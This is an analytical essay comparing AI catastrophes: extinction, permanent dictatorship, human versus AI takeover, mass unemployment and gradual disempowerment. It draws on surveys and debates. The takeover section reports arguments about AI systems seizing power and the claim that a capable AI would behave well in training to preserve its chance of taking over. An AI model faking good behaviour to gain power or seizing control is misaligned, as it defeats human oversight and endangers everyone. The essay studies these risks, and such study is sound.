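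If people add up lives, even a mild preference that future people exist leads to Parfit's conclusion. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, extinction would be more than twice as bad as a catastrophe that killed 80% of people, even if the loss of each future life counted only one two-millionth as much as a death. To avoid this conclusion, a person has to give future lives almost no weight, refuse to add them up, or doubt that they would be good.

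### Why most people disagree with Parfit

About a quarter of the British participants judged extinction uniquely bad when asked the plain question, about half did when reminded of the long term, and about three quarters did when told the future would be very good. The remaining quarter disagreed even then. Different people answered each version, so the researchers never saw anyone change their mind, but the pattern suggests that people disagree with Parfit for several reasons.

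Some of them probably don't think about the future. The reminder contained nothing that participants couldn't have worked out for themselves, yet it more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to hold that view. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) offers a possible cause. In four experiments, people felt less empathy for someone suffering in the future than for someone suffering now, even when they expected the pain to be the same. For people who overlook the future, "error" is a fair description if they would agree with the reminder on reflection, though some participants may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

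Others may share Parfit's values but choose the first difference because they think the future will be mediocre, or that civilisation would never recover from losing 80% of its people. The plain question leaves out whether humanity recovers, so answers to it can't distinguish these people from those who disagree with Parfit about morality.

The remaining quarter had read that humanity would recover and that the future would be long and wonderful. Unless they didn't believe it or weren't paying attention, they weren't forgetting the future or expecting it to be bad. Their answer seems to reflect a moral view that several philosophers defend. It was more common in the American sample, where a third gave the same answer.

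The 23% and the 77% are therefore both poor estimates of how many people would find extinction uniquely bad after thinking it over. In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that the public's views on this may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have never thought much about it.

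## How extinction compares with permanent dictatorship

Schubert and colleagues compared extinction with disasters from which humanity recovers. A permanent dictatorship is harder to place, because humanity survives but never recovers. It would be less bad than extinction if the people living under it had lives worth living, and worse if they were so miserable that an empty world would be better. Several writers on tyranny think such misery is possible, but hardly anyone has asked the public for its view.

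### Mild, harsh and cruel regimes

The comparison depends on how good people's lives would be under the dictatorship, how long it would last, and what humanity's future would otherwise have been.

A mild regime might resemble the state that the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) describes in *The Case for Tyranny*. He expects that technology will eventually let one person cheaply destroy humanity, and suggests that society may then have to watch everyone at all times. People in such a state could live much as they do now, since he isn't defending concentration camps or bans on private property and criticism of the government.

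Bryan Caplan describes a stranger form of permanent dictatorship in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Drugs or genetic engineering might make people so docile that they want to do whatever the government asks, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Such a regime would need little violence. Whether its subjects would have good lives depends on whether a good life requires freedom as well as contentment.

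Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave constant surveillance, extreme poverty and a ban on religion as examples of life in a dystopia run by AI. A human dictator could impose all three. Some people would still value their lives for the sake of family and friends, and others would not.

A cruel regime makes people suffer on purpose. Caplan quotes the official in George Orwell's *1984* who promises a world of "fear and treachery and torment".

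Invented numbers can illustrate how these regimes compare with extinction. Suppose humanity could last another 100 centuries, each century in a free and flourishing world is worth 10 points, and a century without people is worth 0. Leaving aside the deaths, extinction loses 1,000 points. The table gives the severity ratio of extinction to each regime, so a ratio below 1 means the regime is worse than extinction.

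| Regime | Value of a century under it | Loss if it lasts 100 centuries | Severity ratio | Loss if it falls after 10 centuries | Severity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 6 | 400 | 2.5 | 40 | 25 |
| Harsh | 1 | 900 | 1.1 | 90 | 11 |
| Cruel | −5 | 1,500 | 0.67 | 150 | 6.7 |

Only the cruel regime can be worse than extinction, and only if it lasts more than about 67 of the 100 centuries. Ten centuries of it would be horrific, but extinction would be almost seven times as bad, because a good future follows when the regime falls. If nobody knows whether the regime will fall after ten centuries or last for all 100, it is a worse prospect than extinction only if the chance that it lasts is above 63%. These figures assume that something good replaces the regime. If another tyranny replaces it, the successive tyrannies count as one long regime.

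The better future that humanity misses has a less obvious effect. A permanent dictatorship and extinction both destroy that future, so it can't determine which of them is worse. It does determine how far apart they are:

**severity ratio = G ÷ (G − L)**

Here G is the value of a century in the future humanity would otherwise have had, and L is the value of a century under the regime. Raising G from 10 to 100 lowers the ratio for the mild regime from 2.5 to 1.06 and raises the ratio for the cruel one from 0.67 to 0.95. Someone who expects a wonderful future will think that all three regimes are about as bad as extinction. This helps to explain why Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent dystopia. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives the same reason, the loss of a good future for later generations, and concludes that an endless dystopia could be as bad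 as extinction or possibly worse. Someone who expects the future to be only slightly better than a mild dictatorship will think that extinction is much worse than living under one.

The calculation also depends on counting unborn people. Some people think it is no loss if happy people are never born, but bad to bring miserable people into existence. For them, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people now alive, while a permanent cruel regime adds new victims in every generation. They could think the cruel regime many times worse than extinction and still think extinction far worse than the mild regime. BioEdge (2025) reports that the philosopher Roger Crisp has raised a more general doubt without reference to dictatorship, musing that immediate extinction would at least end the collective pain of existence.

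Claims that dictatorship could be worse than extinction usually rely on the cruel case. Caplan writes that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", and supports this with Orwell's passage rather than an argument. His own remarks about docile populations are a reason to doubt that a lasting tyranny would look like *1984*. A ruler whose machines did all the work would also gain little from keeping billions of people in misery, though he might do it out of sadism or neglect. If a permanent dictatorship had a 70% chance of being mild, 20% of being harsh and 10% of being cruel, it would lose 610 points on average, and extinction would be about 1.6 times as bad.

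### Whether a dictatorship could last for ever

The obvious objection is that no regime lasts. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, acknowledges that most totalitarian regimes have survived for only a few decades and that none has come close to dominating the world. The objection applies even to durable regimes. A dictatorship with a 10% chance of falling each century would last ten centuries on average, and its chance of lasting 100 centuries would be about 1 in 38,000.

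Caplan answers that poor performance did not bring down past totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their people starved. Their systems softened later, when new leaders were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth. Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job instead of appointing Mikhail Gorbachev.

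He thinks those new leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from other countries and eventually falls so far behind that those countries can remove it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its officials would have no better society to compare with their own.

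Caplan put numbers on this. His 5% estimate for a totalitarian world government that lasts at least a thousand years changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None specified | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
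| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He admits these are guesses, but they show what he thinks matters most. His estimate changes about threefold depending on who controls genetic screening, and 250-fold depending on the number of countries. Even with a single world government, he thought there was a 75% chance that no such regime would arise and last. A thousand years is also only a tenth of the period in the invented example.

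AI could weaken each of the forces that ended earlier regimes. Caplan doubted that better surveillance of the public would make totalitarian rule last longer, because the real threat to such regimes came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worried more about brain scans that could expose those sceptics and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI might give a ruler accurate lie detection, which could expose any disloyal officials not already replaced by machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine treaties that machines enforce for ever, even if everyone who signed them comes to regret it, and technology that lets believers make their own or their children's beliefs almost impossible to change.

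People disagree more about whether AI could also remove the regime's foreign rivals. Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in 2008 that, because of modern communications, a country was very unlikely to keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do so.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a reason why a short lead might be enough. They imagine two economies on the same path of ever-faster growth, one of them a fixed time ahead. In their example, the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as its rival's at one point and about 150 times as large one step later. This toy model stops working if the rival can shorten the gap by copying or stealing the technology, which Caplan expected rivals to do.

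A regime that removed all these threats could still end. Its rulers could quarrel, or its machines could fail in a way nobody had foreseen. It could also end in extinction, because totalitarian regimes have, as Caplan points out, missed some major disasters until it was too late. So the case for literal permanence is weak, but a dictatorship can be nearly as bad without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely, humanity would keep its potential and still lose most of the expected value of its future.

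### Human takeover and AI takeover

A permanent ruler could be a person or an AI system. Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that a person would plausibly be worse, but some steps in his argument are much stronger than others.

He first argues that AI systems should, on average, behave better than people. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. But developers train AI systems to be helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor a system's behaviour, and even its thinking, far more closely than society can monitor a person.

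Davidson admits that this advantage may shrink if developers train future systems mostly on tasks that a computer marks, such as writing software. Such systems could have less concern for people and a strong drive to finish on schedule and avoid unnecessary work. If they took over, they might waste large parts of the future, though he would still expect them to create a lot that humans value.

But an average AI system or person would not necessarily seize power, so the comparison has to be between those that would. Davidson accepts that this counts against AI, because people know much less about what future AI systems will value than about what humans value. The range of possible AI values is so wide that the worst AI systems could be far worse than the worst humans, even if the average AI system is better than the average human.

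An invented example shows how this could reverse the ranking. Suppose 80% of humans would score 3 as rulers of the world and 20% would score −2, while 80% of AI systems would score 6 and 20% would score −8.

| Who seizes power | Human ruler | AI ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Only those with bad values | −2 | −8 |
| Humans with bad values, and an equal mix of good and bad AI systems | −2 | −1 |

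The bottom row shows Davidson's reply. He argues that whether an AI system seizes power depends less on whether its goals are good than on whether it accepts human control and respects the law. A system with decent goals might take over to better achieve them. A takeover would then prove that developers had failed to make the system obedient, but would be only moderate evidence that they had given it bad values.

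Davidson also expects the kind of person who would seize the world to be unusually self-obsessed, manipulative and callous. Such a person might torment others out of sadism or revenge, which he thinks is less likely in an AI system. But many people behave badly to get ahead, and a ruler who already has everything has less reason to.

Davidson also thinks an AI ruler would be more competent than a human one and so less likely to make a disastrous mistake, for example in handling threats. He calls this "a very big deal" but concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Anyone who took over the world with AI would have excellent advice, so the difference in competence matters only if human rulers tend to ignore that advice.

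The main objection in the online comments on the Forethought essay is that good behaviour in training reveals little about what an AI system values. A capable enough system would behave well whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns rewards and preserves its chance of taking power. If it then took over, its values would probably be close to random from a human point of view, and much worse than the average Davidson starts from.

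Another commenter pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. In one known case, a system learned to recognise rulers in images instead of tumours. A third replied that humans can still understand a goal they didn't intend. The critic accepted this but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand.

Several commenters thought the disagreement was about how hard it is to give AI systems good values. If it is easy, a system that takes over will probably be fairly decent, but if it is hard, a takeover would be a result of failing to do it. Davidson's argument assumes that developers fail to make a system accept human control but largely succeed in making it kind. This is possible, but it is the weakest step in the argument because the same training is supposed to achieve both.

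The critics also thought an AI takeover was much more likely to kill everyone than a human one, since hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. One commenter answered that no human has ever had that much power. The commenter argued that Hitler needed other people's cooperation, while a ruler who could replace anyone with a machine might kill more than 95% of humanity. One critic replied that even then the survivors might one day build something better, whereas extinction would end that chance. This critic thought almost nothing short of endless torture was as bad as extinction. Others said they would prefer extinction by AI to rule by some humans, who might inflict severe suffering.

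People who agree about how AI and human rulers would behave can still rank the two takeovers differently, depending on how bad they think extinction is compared with dictatorship. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than any tyranny will fear AI takeover more if it is more likely to kill everyone, while someone who thinks cruelty is the worst outcome may fear human takeover more.

The comparison also depends on how long the ruler lasts. One commenter preferred a human tyrant because humans sleep, need affection and eventually die, and their heirs may be kinder. Another replied that a person with powerful AI might become immortal and almost impossible to assassinate. If AI solved the problem of succession in this way, human rule would lose one of its main advantages over rule by machines.

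### What people say when they have to choose

No one seems to have asked people directly in a large survey whether extinction or permanent dictatorship would be worse. Grace and colleagues grouped extinction with disempowerment, and so did *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues separated AI dystopia from extinction, but respondents rated the impact of each on its own page and never had to choose between them. The survey also didn't describe the dystopia as permanent. *Discussion Thread*, from a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited readers to vote on whether extra effort should go into preventing extinction or into improving the futures in which humanity survives. That question is about priority, so someone could vote for preventing extinction simply because it looks easier to prevent.

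The nearest historical example is a Cold War poll, taken during a crisis over Berlin, in which Gallup asked people in Britain, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" According to Time magazine, which called the question loaded, 31% chose Communist rule, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer. Only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war, so many probably understood "dead" to include themselves. But Gallup did not specify that the war would kill everyone on Earth or that Communist rule would never end. The high refusal rate may be the most useful result, since many people could also refuse to answer a modern survey.

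Indirect evidence also comes from Caviola and colleagues, who found that participants preferred a world to no world only if about 75% of its people were happy. If they applied the same standard to dictatorships, many would judge a harsh one worse than an empty world. But they were comparing imaginary worlds, and might answer differently if the empty world came about through the deaths of everyone they know.

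In its *AI Roundtable Debate*, the AI company Opper asked six language models whether extinction or permanent dystopia would be worse. Five chose permanent dystopia, but this is not evidence of what people think.

*Survey Results* (2016), from the blog Slate Star Codex, is the closest thing to a survey on this subject. It reports how 1,090 people recruited through social media chose between suffering and oblivion. One question offered a painless death now or life as a McDonald's cashier working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. Another offered ten more happy years or a mostly unhappy life to the age of 120. A third asked how certain people would have to be of going to Heaven before they preferred a world with both Heaven and Hell to one where death is the end. On that question, 320 people required complete certainty, and 69 would have preferred the world with Heaven and Hell even if they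 were certain to go to Hell.

People were split on these questions, and their answers correlated only weakly. Someone who would rather die than work as a cashier was only slightly more likely to choose the short, happy life. The correlations were slightly higher among people who felt strongly about their answers.

Vague wording may explain part of the weakness. One reader would have taken the long life if it were unhappy 60% of the time but not 95%, and "most of your time unhappy" covers both. Others disagreed about what the cashier's life would be like, and some thought they could enjoy it by talking to customers. People's attitudes to suffering may be more consistent than these answers suggest.

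The survey is at most weak evidence of how people compare extinction with permanent dictatorship, even apart from the fact that its respondents were self-selected readers. No question mentioned a dictatorship, and respondents were told to choose whatever would make them happier and ignore the effect on anyone else. A person who would rather die than live under a tyrant might still want humanity to survive, because other people could bear the tyranny or their descendants could outlast it.

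Slate Star Codex also asked whether creating new beings was good, neutral or bad. The replies had almost no correlation with people's choices about their own lives. They correlated only with answers to a question about whether a vast, miserable population was better than a small, happy one. People's choices between suffering and death for themselves therefore seem a poor guide to what they would choose for humanity.

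## How mass unemployment and loss of human agency are weighed

Mass unemployment is near the top of many public lists of AI worries, yet hardly anyone argues that it would be worse than extinction or permanent dictatorship. It probably ranks high more because it seems likely, near and personal than because of how severe people think it would be. Its severity depends on whether people without work would also lose their influence over governments and companies, and whether they could get it back, but polls rarely ask about this.

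### Why unemployment worries so many people

Almost anyone with a job can imagine losing it. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that models give widely different forecasts of which occupations and industries AI threatens, so few workers can be sure they are safe. It also notes that many people fear for their own jobs while a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall impact, though recent American polls show more pessimism. Someone can hold both opinions if they think of unemployment as a hardship that societies survive.

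History gives some support for that view. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, recalls that the economist David Ricardo thought machinery often harmed workers, and that in 1927 the US labour secretary asked whether mechanisation simply dispensed with them. Jobs persisted, although wages later stagnated for many workers in routine occupations.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this pattern by doing the complex work as well. Many economists would answer that there is always some wage at which hiring a person is worthwhile. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that this ignores the trouble of employing people. Companies would not want to hire twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and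 adults might one day seem just as unreliable next to machines. Even if a person were worth hiring at some wage, that wage could be too low to pay for food.

Wages might rise before any of this happened. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) studied twelve industrialised economies and estimated that in all of them, technology that reduced workers' share of national income would still raise their pay. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A decade of rising pay would therefore be weak evidence that jobs were safe.

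### What people lose besides pay

A job can also provide purpose, company and social standing. To measure how much these matter, Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. Respondents rated the importance of things such as salary, a sense of belonging, and "contributing to society or making a difference". Jacobs then sorted 6,224 of them by their strongest motive:

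| Strongest motive | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contribution | 33% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% |
| Community at work | 23% |
| Status | 17% |

The shares were similar across income levels and types of job. But the method understates how many people work mainly for money. About a third of these workers gave two or three motives the same top score, and Jacobs assigned each of them to whichever of those motives the fewest workers rated that highly. Pay received the maximum score most often, so workers who gave the maximum to both pay and another motive were never counted as working mainly for pay. For example, someone who thought pay and purpose were both very important was counted as motivated by purpose.

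Jacobs also asked workers what guaranteed income, as a percentage of their salary, would persuade them to quit. Most would leave for their full salary or less, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120%. The median was 70% among people motivated by pay, 80% among those motivated by purpose and 60% among those motivated by status. Many in the status group planned to start a business or find another job.

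In Jacobs's model, the amount that would just persuade someone to leave is:

**income needed to quit = salary + net non-monetary value of the job**

The net value compares the job's purpose, companionship and status with what the person would have outside it. For a purpose-driven worker who would quit in exchange for 80% of their salary, it is minus 20% of salary, because they would give up a fifth of their income to be free of the job even if they find the work meaningful. Jacobs concludes that a basic income might not make up for the loss of work. The answers suggest that this is true for a sizeable minority, and that most people would expect to be better off if the payments matched their salaries.

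They might be wrong, because they were imagining leaving one job while everybody else kept working. If a whole town lost its work at once, people might find less purpose and company elsewhere. Jacobs also cites earlier research in which welfare payments did not seem to stop workers displaced by technology from turning to populist parties, perhaps because money did not restore their standing.

The survey did not cover the bargaining power that people would lose along with their jobs. Employers and governments have to take into account that workers can strike, resign or refuse an order. Respondents were told that their income would be guaranteed, but people with no bargaining power may have no way to enforce such a guarantee.

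### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but that nothing about these systems makes them do so. People influence the systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't work without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

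People mostly produce things for one another. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work, wages stop reaching consumers, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. This process can start before AI replaces workers, because students and employers have little reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace.

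States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who are willing to carry out orders. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines to keep order would need far less from its citizens. The closest existing examples are "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and can use it to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Resolving the automation paradox* points out that mineral-rich economies often have poor records on democracy, though Norway is an exception and invests its oil profits for the benefit of most citizens. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that could do without them.

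Cultural beliefs that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, an ideology hostile to humans could survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a failure in the economy or the state to spread to the other, rather than be corrected by it. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion. Redistribution also has a drawback, because people who live on state payments depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that citizens might become full-time activists competing for larger payments, which would give governments a reason to shut them out of politics.

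In the final step, people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and in the worst case they can't secure food. This can happen without any AI system disobeying its operators or seeking power. It could also end in human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that kills everyone. He thought the loss of control would most probably come between 2030 and 2040, and the last deaths a decade later. The 50% figure is one person's guess and is much higher than most researchers' estimates.

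### Whether everyone would lose power

The online critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. The owners of AI companies would still receive the profits, and national leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Its author guesses that if AI systems do what people want, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

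In the comments, Kulveit and colleagues' side replied that people can keep formal power while losing real power. For example, British officials still do many things in the King's name, though he has little say in them. Another commenter answered that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. On that reading, the monarchy's decline looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual drift.

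This dispute matters less to the ranking than it might seem, because if the critique is right, a few people end up controlling everything, which for everyone else is close to a dictatorship.

The critique also argues that ordinary people could live on investments or on taxes from AI. A government could give everybody capital and let them spend only the returns, which would make them less dependent on yearly state payments. Duvenaud doubts that ownership would protect people for long. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, but it missed out on most of the new wealth. A reply to the critique adds that people who lose their savings today can still earn a living, but they might starve if their labour had no value.

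### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, in which every feedback loop makes matters worse. But people organise, protest and change their minds, so a trend towards powerlessness could stall or reverse. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, similarly expects humans to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The online critique adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond.

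Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive but to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain the law, and automated surveillance might stop protests before they start. Duvenaud points out that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as happened before the First World War. Governments might also refuse to let citizens use AI that could help them organise against the state.

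Gradual disempowerment might leave little time to respond. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that it could take five to ten years. The economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz replies that no single group was, but that systems that failed people badly enough eventually broke down because they needed people's cooperation.

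Jedlička's objection is strongest against the idea that people would drift into permanent powerlessness without a struggle, but it is less reassuring about the struggle itself. Jedlička thinks major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI, and that the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the prospect of very powerful AI as well as from the technology itself.

### Whether people value control for its own sake

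Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lost their influence but stayed safe and rich, this would still be an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand over decisions to an AI system that shared their goals could be a mistake.

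Matthew Barnett goes further in a comment on an online copy of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He compares it to the decline of the aristocracy, which few people now regret. But the aristocrats' descendants could work and vote like anyone else, while people who had lost their influence to machines might have nothing similar to fall back on.

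Duvenaud defends human control mainly because it protects people. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes a long, pleasant period in which people live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. Eventually land or energy runs short, and a family with an acre to itself looks "criminally decadent" because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings. He accepts that AI might make most decisions in a good future, as long as people would approve of them if asked.

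Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish delegating control from losing it. People routinely let others make decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. On this view, a comfortable life in which people rarely made decisions would not be a catastrophe if they could take back control.

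No large survey seems to have asked whether people would mind losing control if they stayed safe and comfortable. Most Americans in the Associated Press poll thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control, but some might have feared killer robots, while others might have thought that people should run their own affairs whatever the results. The Delphi study's ratings for loss of human agency don't show whether the experts minded the loss itself or what it might lead to.

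The young man who told Change Research in a written answer that he expected people to become more dependent seemed to regret the loss of ability as well as any danger it might bring. The fifth of workers in Jacobs's survey who would refuse 120% of their salary to quit may also value taking part for its own sake, though having a job is different from having a political voice.

Answers about dependence on AI may also refer to something much milder than gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in everyday use of AI and argues that deferring to an AI system is not necessarily a problem. Someone who lets a chatbot plan a holiday has given up a decision but can easily take it back. The paper also describes how everyday disempowerment could contribute to the gradual kind. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and their work reflects values that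 people working alone would not have chosen, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what humans want.

A survey could test whether people value control for its own sake or only as protection by describing two equally safe and prosperous societies, only one of which lets people change how it is run. Anyone who values control only as protection should have no preference between them.

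### Recoverable and permanent harm

The invented scale from the comparison with dictatorship can show how much permanence matters. A century in a free and flourishing world is worth 10 points, and humanity could last another 100 centuries. Suppose a century of mass unemployment and a century of comfortable life without influence are each worth 8 points.

| Outcome | Value of a century under it | How long it lasts | Loss | Severity ratio of extinction to it |
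|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment, then recovery | 8 | 20 years | 0.4 | 2,500 |
| Comfort without influence | 8 | 100 centuries | 200 | 5 |
| Mild dictatorship | 6 | 100 centuries | 400 | 2.5 |
| Poverty without influence | 1 | 100 centuries | 900 | 1.1 |

The first two outcomes are equally bad in any given year, but the permanent one is 500 times as bad overall. Unemployment therefore ranks far below extinction and dictatorship if it is a shock from which society recovers, but near dictatorship if it permanently removes people's political leverage. Even a 1-in-500 chance that the shock led to a permanent loss of influence would roughly double its expected harm.

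How much people value a comfortable life without influence matters just as much. Someone who thinks such a life is as good as a free one would give it 10 points, so the loss would be zero. Someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good life might give it 4, which would make it worse than the mild dictatorship.

A poll about job losses can't distinguish between these views. The first years would look much the same whether or not society later recovered, with people losing work and governments deciding how much to pay them. Of two people who said they were "very concerned" about jobs, one could be thinking of a bad recession and the other of the end of democracy.

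Permanence matters much less to someone who counts only people now alive. If those people have about 50 years left, losing their influence for life counts as 1 point of harm, compared with 0.4 for 20 years of unemployment and 5 for extinction. This person would still rank extinction as the worst, but would consider a permanent loss of influence only two and a half times as bad as 20 years of unemployment.

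## What changes a person's ranking

Most people have spent little time comparing AI catastrophes, so new information might change which ones worry them most. In experiments, reading about extinction makes people take it somewhat more seriously, but they still rate present harms as more likely. Hearing about a real incident may change more minds than an expert's warning. These studies mostly measured how concerned people were or how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and none compared the same person's ranking of several catastrophes before and after receiving new information.

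### Whether one worry crowds out another

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how public debate handles risk, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Their advice is based on the distraction hypothesis, the idea that worry about extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses.

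Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea on 10,800 people in three experiments, publishing their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

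Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average ratings. The last column corrects for apparent effects that arise by chance when many hypotheses are tested.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically clear? |
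|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
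| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines had a modest effect. A rise of 0.28 is about 7% of the range of a five-point scale. The only sign of crowding out came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. This fall did not recur in the larger June experiment, whose result is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

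These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which a person who reads about extinction becomes less worried about bias or jobs. They are weaker evidence about what people would put first if they had to choose, as a voter with one vote or a legislature with limited time must. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, not of years of news coverage.

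Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms often have governments, companies and funders in mind, so surveys of individual readers can't settle the dispute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one version of the critics' argument, in which talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by feeding hype and investment. It suggests that ChatGPT probably caused the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. But it grants that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation instead.

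The experiments also help to explain why present harms rank higher. The University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work, announced their results under the title *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Yet participants in June rated the impact of catastrophic and present harms about equally, and rated catastrophe lower on capability and likelihood. To get these people to rank extinction higher, someone would therefore have to persuade them that it could happen, or that it would be far worse than the harms they already see.

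### Which messages move people to act

The October 2025 message test by Trippenbach and colleagues looked at what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The messages about jobs did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

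Messages about children also did very well. Existential risk performed worst or second-worst of the themes in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This ranking doesn't show which outcome people think is worst. Someone could believe that extinction would be far worse than unemployment but doubt that extinction will happen, or that a petition would help prevent it. With only three messages per theme, one clumsily worded message can also lower the theme's average considerably. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did very badly. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

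Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they want public pressure to produce stronger AI regulation. They had no obvious reason to want messages about existential risk to do worse than others, since they say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But they wrote the messages and use the results to support a campaign strategy, so it would be valuable for researchers with no stake in that strategy to repeat the study.

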